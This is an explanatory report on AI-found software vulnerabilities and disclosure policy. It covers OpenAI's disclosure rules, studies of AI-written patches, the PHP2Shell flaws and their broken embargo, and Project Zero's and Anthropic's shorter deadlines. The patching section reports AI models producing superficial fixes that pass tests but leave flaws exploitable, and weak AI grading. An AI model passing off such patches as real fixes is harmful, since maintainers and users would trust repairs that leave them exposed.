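OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) requires a security engineer to review every report that began with an automated system. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only with the recipient's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if nobody answers, if the recipient hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", or if the law or the public interest requires it. The policy doesn't define diligence, so a vendor can't know how long it has to act. OpenAI also alerts its own teams if it uses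 the affected software, which lets them respond before other users know about the flaw. OpenAI expected to change the rules substantially as security research became more automated.

Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely is riskier when other people are finding the same one. OpenAI staff found a flaw in Firefox during safety tests of GPT-5.5. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers attack popular products. OpenAI says five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the patch. If so, several of them had probably been relying on the same flaw.

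### How a model writes and tests a patch

A model can't tell whether its patch works just by reading it, so most systems make it run the code. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested AI agents on 63 crashes in 24 projects. Each patch went through much the same automatic checks that Zhang and colleagues had used. If a patch failed any of them, the agent received the error message and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

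Trail of Bits published a stricter procedure in October, based on its merged patches and thousands of its engineers' sessions with Codex. The agent must reproduce the bug on a running copy of the software, show that the patch stops it, and then remove the patch and show that the bug returns. The last step catches cases where something else, such as a change in the test environment, made the bug go away.

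The procedure also requires the agent to make the code enforce the rule that the bug broke. In libtile, the program must never write beyond the memory it reserved. An inadequate patch might reject images whose recorded width is below ten pixels. The demonstration file would no longer trigger the bug and the tests would pass, but an attacker could still exploit it with a width of eleven. A proper patch compares the size of the pixel data with the reserved memory, whatever the width.

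Another set of agents then looks for regressions, meaning things that worked before the patch but not after it. This procedure raised 25% fewer false alarms on Trail of Bits' own patches than an agent told simply to review the change. However, it failed to gather enough evidence to confirm some regressions that the engineers knew were real.

A person is still needed because running a program doesn't show everything it is supposed to do. Someone has to know whether users depend on an odd behaviour that the patch removes, or whether the same mistake can be reached another way. OpenAI's guide, *Remediate vulnerability backlog*, recommends handling one finding at a time and keeping each change small, which also makes review easier.

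### Whether the patches are any good

Results from 2025 depended heavily on who graded them. In the automatically scored tests of *BountyBench* (2025), OpenAI's Codex CLI succeeded on 90% of the patching tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code on 87.5%. But the experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed the study's automated checks. Maintainers are demanding about ordinary code too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They also reviewed a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad.

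Google DeepMind announced its CodeMender agent in October 2025, after six months in which it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. At that stage, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. CodeMender uses debugging tools and a second model that criticises each change. It can also rewrite code to prevent a whole class of flaws, and it added automatic bounds checks to parts of the image library libwebp. Such fixes are much closer to what FFmpeg's maintainers wanted from Google than reports without patches. As with Patch the Planet, the number of accepted fixes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

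1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the worst results. The password-manager company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recent flaws that each required changes in several places. Of 6,080 patches, 26% fixed the flaw cleanly and another 20% fixed it but changed something unrelated. The other 54% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. For a flaw in the Spring AI software, both models often wrote patches like the superficial libtile one, altering certain characters in the input but leaving the dangerous component in use.

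Some of the models' instructions were deliberately wrong, but the clean share reached only 31% even when all the guidance was correct. 1Password has since acknowledged that its default settings and cost limits may have limited the models' performance.

The grading was also weak. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile post on a personal blog, points to evidence of this in 1Password's own paper. The two models graded the patches, and their verdicts agreed with the human reviewers only 66% of the time. For one Linux flaw, the official fix used as the answer key contained an error, and the graders caught it in 24 of the 248 patches that repeated it. The post treats this as proof that the headline figures are false. That is partly fair, but the grading mistakes it describes made the patches look better than they were, so the true share of clean fixes could be below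 26%.

Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner, also objected that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. In October it published a review of its own record, reporting 21 regressions in just over 130 merged patches, or up to one patch in six. Sixteen regressions broke some function, four affected building or testing the software, and one slowed it down. None weakened a security protection. Engineers and maintainers had read all the patches, but these regressions still got through. There may be more, since the 21 came from a single search by agents. The record is still far better than 1Password's results, presumably because people discarded or repaired many of the bad patches before anyone merged them.

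1Password did not measure how often people make the same mistakes, but the flawed answer key was the Linux maintainers' own first fix. According to flyingpenguin, developers of the freenginx web server also replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own version, which let a visitor crash the server.

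## The PHP2Shell disclosure of October 2026

PHP2Shell is the name of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, including every site built on WordPress. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an attacker without an account run any code on a web server. Calif found the first in August 2026 through Patch the Planet, and PHP's developers released fixes for both on 21 October.

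Each flaw has a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. Both are in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code contained no mistakes. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), written for the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that at least one of the flaws affects every PHP version released in the last decade. PHP's developers could not update all the affected servers themselves. They spent ten weeks preparing the fix in private and brought in outside organisations to help. The secrecy broke down in the last two days of that period.

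### Who found which flaw

Calif began its audit on 30 July. According to Calif's *php2shell*, the team didn't expect to find anything critical, because other companies had already searched PHP extensively with AI. But it could draw on the work of Stefan Esser, a PHP security specialist who found an attack involving PHP's memory limit in 2004. Calif asked questions that followed up on his findings, and by 1 August it had the first pieces of an attack on WordPress. It then found two more routes that worked reliably on common server set-ups. That search probably took up much of the ten days before Calif reported the flaw.

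The dates of the reports come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). (The Foundation pays several of the language's core developers.)

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts its audit |
| 1 August | Calif finds the first pieces of an attack |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same underlying flaw |
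| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | Date of the first recorded attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix early |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fix |
| 23 October | PHP publishes a follow-up advisory |

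Calif, OpenAI and Wiz did not all find the same flaws, although many accounts credit them jointly with both. The reports of 11 August concerned the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, which involves PHP running out of memory. The Foundation identifies the source of the second, CVE-2026-109619, only as "the reporter". OpenAI credits Calif with one critical flaw and Wiz with finding both independently, so Wiz probably discovered the second.

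The Foundation also describes OpenAI's report of 11 August as independent of Calif's. The two teams may have worked independently, but Calif was in OpenAI's programme and used its GPT-5.6 Sol model, so it isn't very surprising that both found the same flaw. Wiz's report is better evidence that others could find it too.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to AI. Tzadik and colleagues write that the flaws had been present for decades, and that proving an attack possible took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Calif had a capable model and someone who remembered what had gone wrong in 2004. A model alone had apparently not been enough earlier in the year, when the Foundation scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, with help from Alpha-Omega. The out-of-memory flaw became the Foundation's top priority only on 11 August, so the Mythos scan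 had presumably not produced a working attack.

Calif found the flaw in about two days, but PHP's developers needed ten weeks to fix it. The faulty code manages memory and handles errors, which PHP does on nearly every request. A careless change could have broken existing websites, slowed them down or forced developers to rewrite many third-party extensions. The same mistake could also occur in many places. "We have to fix every place where this happens," Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Three developers did most of this work, and they could drop everything else because the Foundation employs them full time.

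Confirming the report was easy by comparison. Calif emailed Dusch to ask for an urgent meeting and showed a minimal attack running on a test system. Once PHP's security team saw the attack, everyone agreed it was real.

### Who heard before the public

The finders told PHP's security team first. Most of the other organisations given early notice distribute PHP to the people who run websites. The PHP project publishes source code, which others turn into software that can be installed on a server. Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat make packages for their versions of Linux. Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and other publishers build their own images on top of those. Each needed the patch early to have an update ready on release day. Because the flaws were so severe, the team also helped adapt the fix to versions that PHP no longer supports.

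OpenAI and Wiz notified large cloud hosts, where they had contacts that PHP's team lacked. PHP's team also worked with companies such as Cloudflare that run web application firewalls, filters that can block an attack before it reaches the website. These companies could write rules in advance to protect sites whose owners were slow to install the patch.

OpenAI and its partners also told governments. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, lists the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and unnamed international partners as recipients. Zorz mentions no other AI developer among them. The EU agency ENISA took part in a joint statement about the release, but that doesn't establish that it knew beforehand. Rival developers might have used a warning to watch for customers asking their models to attack PHP,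 but they would also have been among the organisations best able to work out the flaws from a hint.

The exact order of events after 11 August is less certain, but it was probably similar to the five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed for future cases, based on its experience with PHP. As Zorz describes the process, maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it. Selected distributors, hosts and security companies then get early notice, followed by governments. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group, and after the release everyone helps operators install the patch.

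Each additional recipient can protect more users but can also leak. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking before the release, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. A large Linux distributor or Cloudflare can protect a vast number of sites, while the hundredth recipient may protect only a few. The real probabilities are unknown, but this is a reason to tell the most useful recipients first and to stop well before telling everyone who would like to know.

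A distributor told three days before the release has less time to leak than one told in August, but also less time to build and test a package. OpenAI proposes considering how long each organisation needs to act, its role in protecting others, and its ability to keep a secret. Recipients would get only the information their job requires. A network operator, for example, might receive log entries that reveal an attack instead of the attack itself. This precaution has limits because, as OpenAI acknowledges, "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

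### The leak and the broken embargo

PHP had planned to publish its security release on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. A CVE number contains no technical information, but people could infer from these two that PHP had serious flaws and that a fix was probably close. PHP announced the release and moved it a day earlier, while distributors were still preparing their packages. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that Ondřej Surý, one of the people who then had to produce installable packages in a hurry, is a volunteer.

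In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, describes what happened next. Half an hour after PHP's announcement, Calif mistakenly posted a video of a working attack. Chainguard had received the patch under embargo as a distributor. The next morning, it published container images that included the fix, more than six hours before the new release time.

The images also revealed the fix to attackers, and Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an attack much faster than before. Chainguard's customers could update at once, but users of most other distributions had no fix to install.

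Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision. By his account, the company shipped early "when exploits hit in the wild", and its general policy is to follow coordinated disclosure unless there is evidence of active attacks. Lorenc later apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers but stood by the decision. The PHP Foundation called it a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, also concludes that the exploit reports Lorenc relied on don't hold up. Dusch had checked several of the screenshots on social media, and the attacks in them worked only against a container that someone had specially modified. (Fakes also circulated after Esser's discovery in 2004, according to Calif. Those were traps that compromised the computer of anyone who ran them.)

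Lorenc and the Foundation could both be right, because attackers don't have to publish the tools they use. Active exploitation is also one of CERT/CC's reasons for publishing early, but early publication is meant to let users protect themselves, and Chainguard's release helped only some of them do so. If Chainguard had evidence of attacks, it should have shared that evidence with the whole group, since PHP had already moved the date once. The group might still have decided to wait for the packages, because an early release would have left many users with a warning and no update.

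Lorenc also told The Register that a researcher had mentioned an upcoming PHP bug, and that Chainguard's staff found the same flaws that night with a frontier model. Chainguard was describing its own work during a dispute, but the account is plausible because Calif had needed only a couple of days. Moussouris says that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". On that view, the CVE numbers and PHP's announcement of 20 October also revealed something. Once the numbers were public, PHP had little choice but to make the announcement, because website owners needed to know that an urgent update was coming.

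It is hard to tell how much damage the early images did, because before they appeared attackers had already seen the CVE numbers, PHP's warning and perhaps Calif's video. Some had apparently known about the flaws for days.

### Attacks before and after the patch

*PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other security companies also saw attempts before PHP published the fix.

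These records are good evidence that by 17 October someone outside the original group knew something about the flaws or was testing an attack on them. They don't establish that any of the early attempts succeeded, or show how the attackers knew. The CVE numbers leaked three days later, so that leak can't explain the first attempt. One of the organisations that heard early might have accidentally disclosed something, or an attacker might have found the flaw independently, as Wiz did. The first recorded attempt could even have come from someone who was entitled to know and was testing a defence.

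These records make Lorenc's defence look somewhat better, but SecurityWeek published its reports only after Chainguard had shipped. The reports would justify the decision only if Lorenc had known about the same attempts at the time.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, since Calif discovered them eleven weeks before the first recorded attempt to exploit them. But security companies see only the attacks that reach their own sensors, and an attacker with a valuable secret exploit would use it sparingly. According to Calif, two companies that sold attack tools developed private exploits after 2004 for the flaw Esser had found. Someone could have done the same with these flaws without leaving a public trace.

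*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many website owners took their sites offline before the release as a precaution. Government agencies and media organisations were among those that shut down services, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter that rightly warns against treating the downtime as a sign that the sites had been hacked. Shutting down a server protects it completely but also makes its services unavailable, which is part of what an attacker might want, so it makes sense mainly when the wait for a patch is short.

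In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) thought that by 30 October a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted. Five days later, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) said that a new exploit combining the flaws "ravages servers". Both could be accurate, because servers that escaped the first week stayed vulnerable until someone updated them. But "ravages" is a dramatic word, and a count of compromised servers would be far more informative.

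There appears to be no published figure for how many servers have received the fix either. The patch gap is probably long. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and InfoQ describes operators spending release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked. *PHP2Shell and Docker* (Kubisz, 2026) explains why this was difficult for people who run their own services. A budgeting program, a wiki and a webmail service may each come in a container with its own copy of PHP, often without the owner being told. The owner can't update that copy in the usual way and has to wait for the publisher to rebuild the image, which some do within hours and others take days to do. For a few popular images, a routine rebuild would not pick up the fix.

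On 23 October, PHP advised even users of the updated versions to turn off a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads until the next regular release. The advice probably concerns CVE-2026-115560, another unpatched flaw that The Hacker News mentions. Dusch considered the problem minor by comparison, and users who had applied all of the temporary protections PHP recommended on 21 October were already covered.

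### What PHP's developers knew in 2024

Calif traces the out-of-memory flaw to a 2020 report to the PHP project that seemed harmless at the time. In 2024, the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, a core developer noticed the first signs of the flaw. The team considered how an attacker might use it but found no concrete way, and gave priority to other problems with a clear impact.

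Ferreira's headline is therefore right that a small group of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. But they knew of a mistake in the code and a theoretical danger, not a working attack. The Foundation's account also covers only the first of the two flaws.

Calif says the delay happened because nobody had proved the bug exploitable, and Whittaker gives a similar explanation. The Foundation says its developers had designed several possible fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to overload a server, or required changes to third-party extensions that seemed impossible to coordinate. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

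Better triage would have solved only part of the problem. A higher severity rating would have moved the flaw up the list, but someone would still have had to accept one of the imperfect fixes. Those fixes presumably had much the same drawbacks in August 2026, but Calif's demonstration that month made further delay harder to defend than an imperfect choice. The security team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

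The developers' triage reasoning in 2024 was fairly sensible. When skilled people look for an attack and fail, attackers will probably find it difficult too, and a small team has more urgent work. AI models have weakened that argument by making it much easier to search for the missing steps. A project could respond by having a model try to exploit old bugs that developers had set aside as unexploitable. The model's failure would be only modest reassurance, since earlier AI audits of PHP had apparently missed this attack.

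Treating every suspicious bug as critical would be worse, since most real bugs, like those OSS Scanner reported to curl, may not be vulnerabilities. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom reads each report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict.

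A better criterion might be how much depends on the faulty code. The out-of-memory flaw was in a part of PHP used by nearly every request on most of the world's websites. That was clear in 2024, even without proof of an attack, and was a reason to make one person responsible for the fix and set a date for choosing between the alternatives.

The Foundation's other explanation was a lack of resources. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to help pay for its security. It has a good case, because paid staff could work on the fix around the clock after 11 August, which would be a lot to ask of volunteers. But money alone wouldn't have ended the disagreement over which fix to choose.

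### The comparison with the DNS flaw of 2008

Moussouris sees PHP2Shell as a new version of an old problem. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw affected products from many vendors, and Kaminsky asked Moussouris, who was then at Microsoft, to help gather the people needed to coordinate a fix. She describes the effort as the first attempt at a disclosure among so many parties.

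The vendors released patches that fixed the flaw without making it obvious what the flaw was. Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had time to install the patches. The details stayed secret for 13 days after their release, until the security company Matasano accidentally published them in a blog post.

In both cases, people worked privately for a long time on a flaw in something that much of the internet depends on, and some who knew the secret accidentally published it. In 2008, users had almost two weeks to install the patch before the details appeared. But in 2026, PHP's embargo started to fail about a day before there was a patch, and mass attacks followed shortly after the patch was released.

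Some of the methods that helped in 2008 would be less effective today. Hiding a patch's purpose gains less time now that models can help attackers read the patch. PHP's developers also had to correct the same mistake in many places, which must have made the change hard to disguise. Kaminsky could appeal personally to a fairly small group of researchers, but Moussouris thinks the community is now too large for a polite request to work.

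Moussouris also points out that the finders add to the risk. Each new finder becomes another party to an embargo that can't include everyone. By late August, three organisations had reported the PHP flaws, each with its own staff, partners and interest in publicity. Coordinators can choose which distributors to tell, but they have no control over who else finds the flaws and may not know about a finder who doesn't report them.

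This makes a long embargo riskier, but it doesn't mean PHP should have published in August, when its developers had no fix. A warning without one would have left website owners with little choice but to disable features or shut down. The ten weeks were also within the usual 90-day deadline. It would have helped more to start in 2024, when far fewer people could have turned the bug into an attack.

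Krazit regards the cooperation as in some ways a model for AI companies and security researchers, but one that broke down "at the moment of truth". That assessment seems fair to the people who found and fixed the flaws. They kept the technical details private for most of the ten weeks, and many users had updates or firewall rules available on the day of the release. The failures came from an unexplained leak, a mistaken post and one distributor's decision to go first, and any large group is likely to have problems like these eventually.

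Moussouris expects many more such disclosures as AI-assisted bug finders examine the same basic software. On the day of the release, OpenAI said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and was working to fix them. It also said it expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". Many of the same distributors, cloud hosts and firewall companies will presumably need advance notice of those too, so they may soon have to keep several vulnerabilities of this scale secret at once.

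## Shorter disclosure deadlines at Google Project Zero and Anthropic

Google Project Zero and Anthropic both announced in November 2026 that they were shortening their 90-day disclosure deadlines. The main reason both gave was that AI models can now find flaws, so a flaw reported in private is less likely to stay private for three months. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's change on 13 November in *Policy and Disclosure*, and Anthropic announced its own on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

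| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high flaws, 45 for others |
| Starts | 13 November 2026 | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
| Extensions | None as a rule (formerly 14 days) | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days, with 7 more on request |
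| Maintainer doesn't reply | No separate rule | Outside coordinator after 15 days (formerly 30), then publication at the deadline |
| Technical details after a patch | On the deadline date, or earlier if the vendor asks | Usually 30 days after the patch (formerly 45) |
| Exceptions | Rare, for example some hardware flaws | Critical infrastructure, changes to internet standards, unusually complex fixes |

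Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

Project Zero calls its policy "Full X", where X is the number of days before it publishes a flaw's details. Under the previous *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. It now publishes them on day 90, so a vendor that patches quickly currently gets more secrecy than before. From February it would publish the same details on day 60, and from 2028 on day 30, which is 17 days before the patch.

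ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a 2020 trial in which Project Zero already published on day 90 whether or not a fix existed, unless it agreed otherwise with the vendor. Project Zero added the 14-day grace period in 2015 in response to complaints from Microsoft and Apple, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened*.

Project Zero dropped the grace period partly because it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Under the old rules, it often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a bug was fixed. It will still track fixes and say when one is missing, but whether a bug is fixed won't change the publication date.

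### Big Sleep and early announcements

Some of Google's reports come from Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero built to search for vulnerabilities. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* traces Big Sleep's origins to Naptime, a 2024 project that gave language models specialised tools for vulnerability research. In 2025 Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

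Big Sleep's reports are also part of Reporting Transparency, Project Zero's trial of announcing early which products it has reported flaws in. Willis hoped these announcements would let the public track a fix until it reaches users' devices.

The lists have only partly achieved that. By 3 November, Google Project Zero had recorded fixes for 57 of the flaws it reported in 2026, but the column for the first protected device read "Unknown" for 46 of them. One of the few informative entries, in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, shows that Samsung fixed an image flaw on 7 October 2025 and that the first phone known to have received the fix got it three weeks later.

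Willis's assurance that the announcements wouldn't help attackers was more convincing when Project Zero had few open reports. The November list shows 25 unfixed reports about Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes picture files. This could help an attacker decide where to point a model, although image codecs were already an obvious target. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the trial from the start.

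### How likely someone else is to find the flaw

The case for shorter deadlines rests mainly on rediscovery. A simple model shows why the rate matters. If outsiders find a particular flaw at a constant average rate r, the chance that nobody has found it after time t is e^(−rt), so the chance that somebody has is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

The rates in this table are invented, and a month is 30 days.

| Invented rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
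|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20% a month | 18% | 26% | 45% |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by about two percentage points at the lower rate, which is hardly worth rushing a patch for, and by 27 points at the higher rate.

Before AI models could do this work, the lower rate was closer to the truth. Project Zero conceded in its older FAQ that it couldn't know when an attacker had already found a flaw, only that this happened often enough to affect policy. Two studies from 2017 estimated the rate of rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that outsiders found about 6% of a private collection of flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* used public bug records and estimated 15% to 20%. Those figures work out to roughly 0.5% to 2% a month.

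Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2026. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but doesn't say how much more. The most direct evidence comes from Linux developers. The kernel's *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* reports that submissions to the kernel's security list rose in two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, many of them duplicates. In another example of duplicate discovery, Wiz independently found the PHP flaws of October.

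But Linux and PHP attract unusual attention, and a small library might have only one person scanning it. Even in popular code, some flaws stay hidden from most searchers. AISLE found new flaws in curl after Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had found none.

The rate r probably differs from flaw to flaw. If several people find an easy flaw on the same day, a 30-day embargo is little better than a 90-day one. A flaw that takes an unusual tool and a year's work to find might stay secret for much longer than 90 days. The rate can also jump when a new model comes out, which the formula doesn't include.

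The formula also leaves out what happens at the deadline. Publishing an unfixed flaw makes it nearly certain that attackers know about it. If the fix takes 71 days whatever the deadline, the invented 20% rate gives a 38% chance that somebody else finds the flaw before it is fixed. Publishing on day 30 would leave every user exposed to a publicly known flaw for 41 days. A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly if it makes the fix arrive sooner.

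Rediscovery by an attacker also differs from publication. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, points out that attackers who run a model probably have the same trouble as defenders in telling real flaws from false ones. They don't have to do that sorting when Project Zero publishes a report.

### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

Both companies also had to decide how long to withhold the details of a flaw once a patch is out. Silvanovich now regards Project Zero's old 30-day wait as pointless. Attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero considers assuming no delay at all "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of their behaviour. On this view, withholding the details mostly leads defenders to believe, wrongly, that the flaw is still secret.

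Silvanovich gives no measurements, but the claim extends a long-standing position. Project Zero's older FAQ noted that most defenders, unlike attackers, lack the resources to analyse patches in depth. Publishing the details therefore helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use them to test a fix or detect an attack. The mass attacks on PHP shortly after its patch are consistent with the claim, although attackers had seen several hints before the release.

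*Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a piece of security marketing from Critical Start, puts the average time to exploit at seven days *before* public disclosure. That average reflects attacks on flaws that were still secret, so it doesn't measure how fast attackers turn patches into exploits.

Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users can install the patch first. Its policy allows a longer wait if the software is very widely used or difficult to update, and a shorter one if the details are already public.

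The disagreement depends on which attackers one worries about. Anthropic's write-up gives little help to a skilled group with a good model but a lot to people who only copy working attacks, though there will be fewer of those people as models do more of the analysis for them. Thirty days may also be too short for many users. HCLSoftware's *Zero Day Vulnerability Mitigation Playbook*, a sales document, cites a figure from Verizon's 2026 report that organisations take an average of 43 days to patch an open vulnerability.

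In practice, the two policies won't differ much on this point until 2028. If a vendor patches on day 20, Project Zero publishes 70 days later under "Full 90" and will publish 10 days later under "Full 30".

### Whether vendors can fix flaws faster

Anthropic argues that the old deadlines were set for fixes that "moved at human speed", and that models can now help write them. Project Zero's lists offer a way to check whether vendors have become quicker at fixing bugs. The lists cover reports since June 2025. For each limit, the table counts only reports old enough to have reached it by 3 November 2026. It omits one 2025 report with no fix time.

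| Year of report | Fixed within 30 days | Fixed within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 of 38 (8%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| 2026 | 18 of 84 (21%) | 32 of 74 (43%) |

Vendors now fix flaws faster, but part of the change comes from a different mix of software. Project Zero reported four flaws in FreeType, an open-source library that draws text, and its maintainers fixed all of them within four days. Linux developers took seven to 31 days. Samsung took more than two months to fix most of its flaws. Apple fixed two of the image flaws reported on 25 August in 20 days and two others in 62 days, while ten reported the same day were still open in November.

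At this pace, a 30-day rule would have made 66 unfixed flaws public from the first nine months of 2026, more than the 60 that Project Zero published without a patch between 2015 and July 2025. The real number would be lower, because vendors working to a 90-day deadline had little reason to finish in 30. But it would have to be much lower for Project Zero to say again that it discloses only "a handful" of unfixed flaws.

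Five of the six reports from 2026 that had missed even the 90-day deadline concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

Anthropic has its own backlog of overdue reports. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws already remain unfixed past a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the new one.

Maintainers seem able to move faster when a flaw is serious. Stenberg writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's developers brought their October release forward by a few weeks after receiving one significant report, and fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities in the same release. But a shorter deadline leaves less time for human review, and some of Trail of Bits' patches broke something even after such review.

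### Should serious flaws have shorter deadlines?

Anthropic gives maintainers 30 days before it discloses critical- and high-severity flaws, and 45 days for the rest. Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

The expected harm from a secret flaw depends on both how likely attackers are to find it and how severe it is. If attackers are equally likely to find two flaws, the one that lets them take over a computer deserves attention first. But publishing that flaw without a fix also does more damage. Severity is therefore a clearer reason for a vendor to fix a flaw quickly than for a finder to publish it early.

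Project Zero reports only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security, so it has less need to sort them. Anthropic also reports many minor flaws, often to volunteers, who can at least use the two deadlines to decide where to start.

Anthropic's policy leaves more room for dispute than Project Zero's. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high appears to gain 15 days. This could matter often, since maintainers have rated far fewer of Anthropic's findings high or critical than Claude has. Project Zero wanted a policy that software could apply automatically, and a deadline that depended on severity would have brought back the negotiations.

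### The vendors' objections

Vendors have long resisted deadlines. Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors* records Microsoft's position at the time that a good patch must balance quality and speed, and that no fixed date can therefore suit every fix.

Google had just introduced its seven-day limit for flaws already under attack, reasoning that every extra day of silence lets attackers compromise more devices. Google accepts that seven days may be too short for a patch, but considers it long enough to tell users how to protect themselves, for example by switching off a service. The limit still applies, unchanged, to Project Zero's reports.

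Before choosing the new schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried most that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also thought a harsh deadline would lead vendors to prioritize Project Zero's reports over more severe flaws reported by others, and that some vendors might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying.

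Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in steps, which gives vendors almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day rule. This is a reasonable reply to the first and last of these worries, but it doesn't do much about queue-jumping. Project Zero has suggested that queue-jumping would fade as more researchers adopted deadlines and vendors had to rank flaws by their impact. Anthropic's change may help, but a vendor with two sets of 30-day deadlines may handle both sets of reports before any that have no deadline.

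### Maintainers who want less secrecy, and those who want more time

Open-source maintainers had been arguing about embargoes for months before either announcement. In the spring, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Handling each report under embargo adds work.

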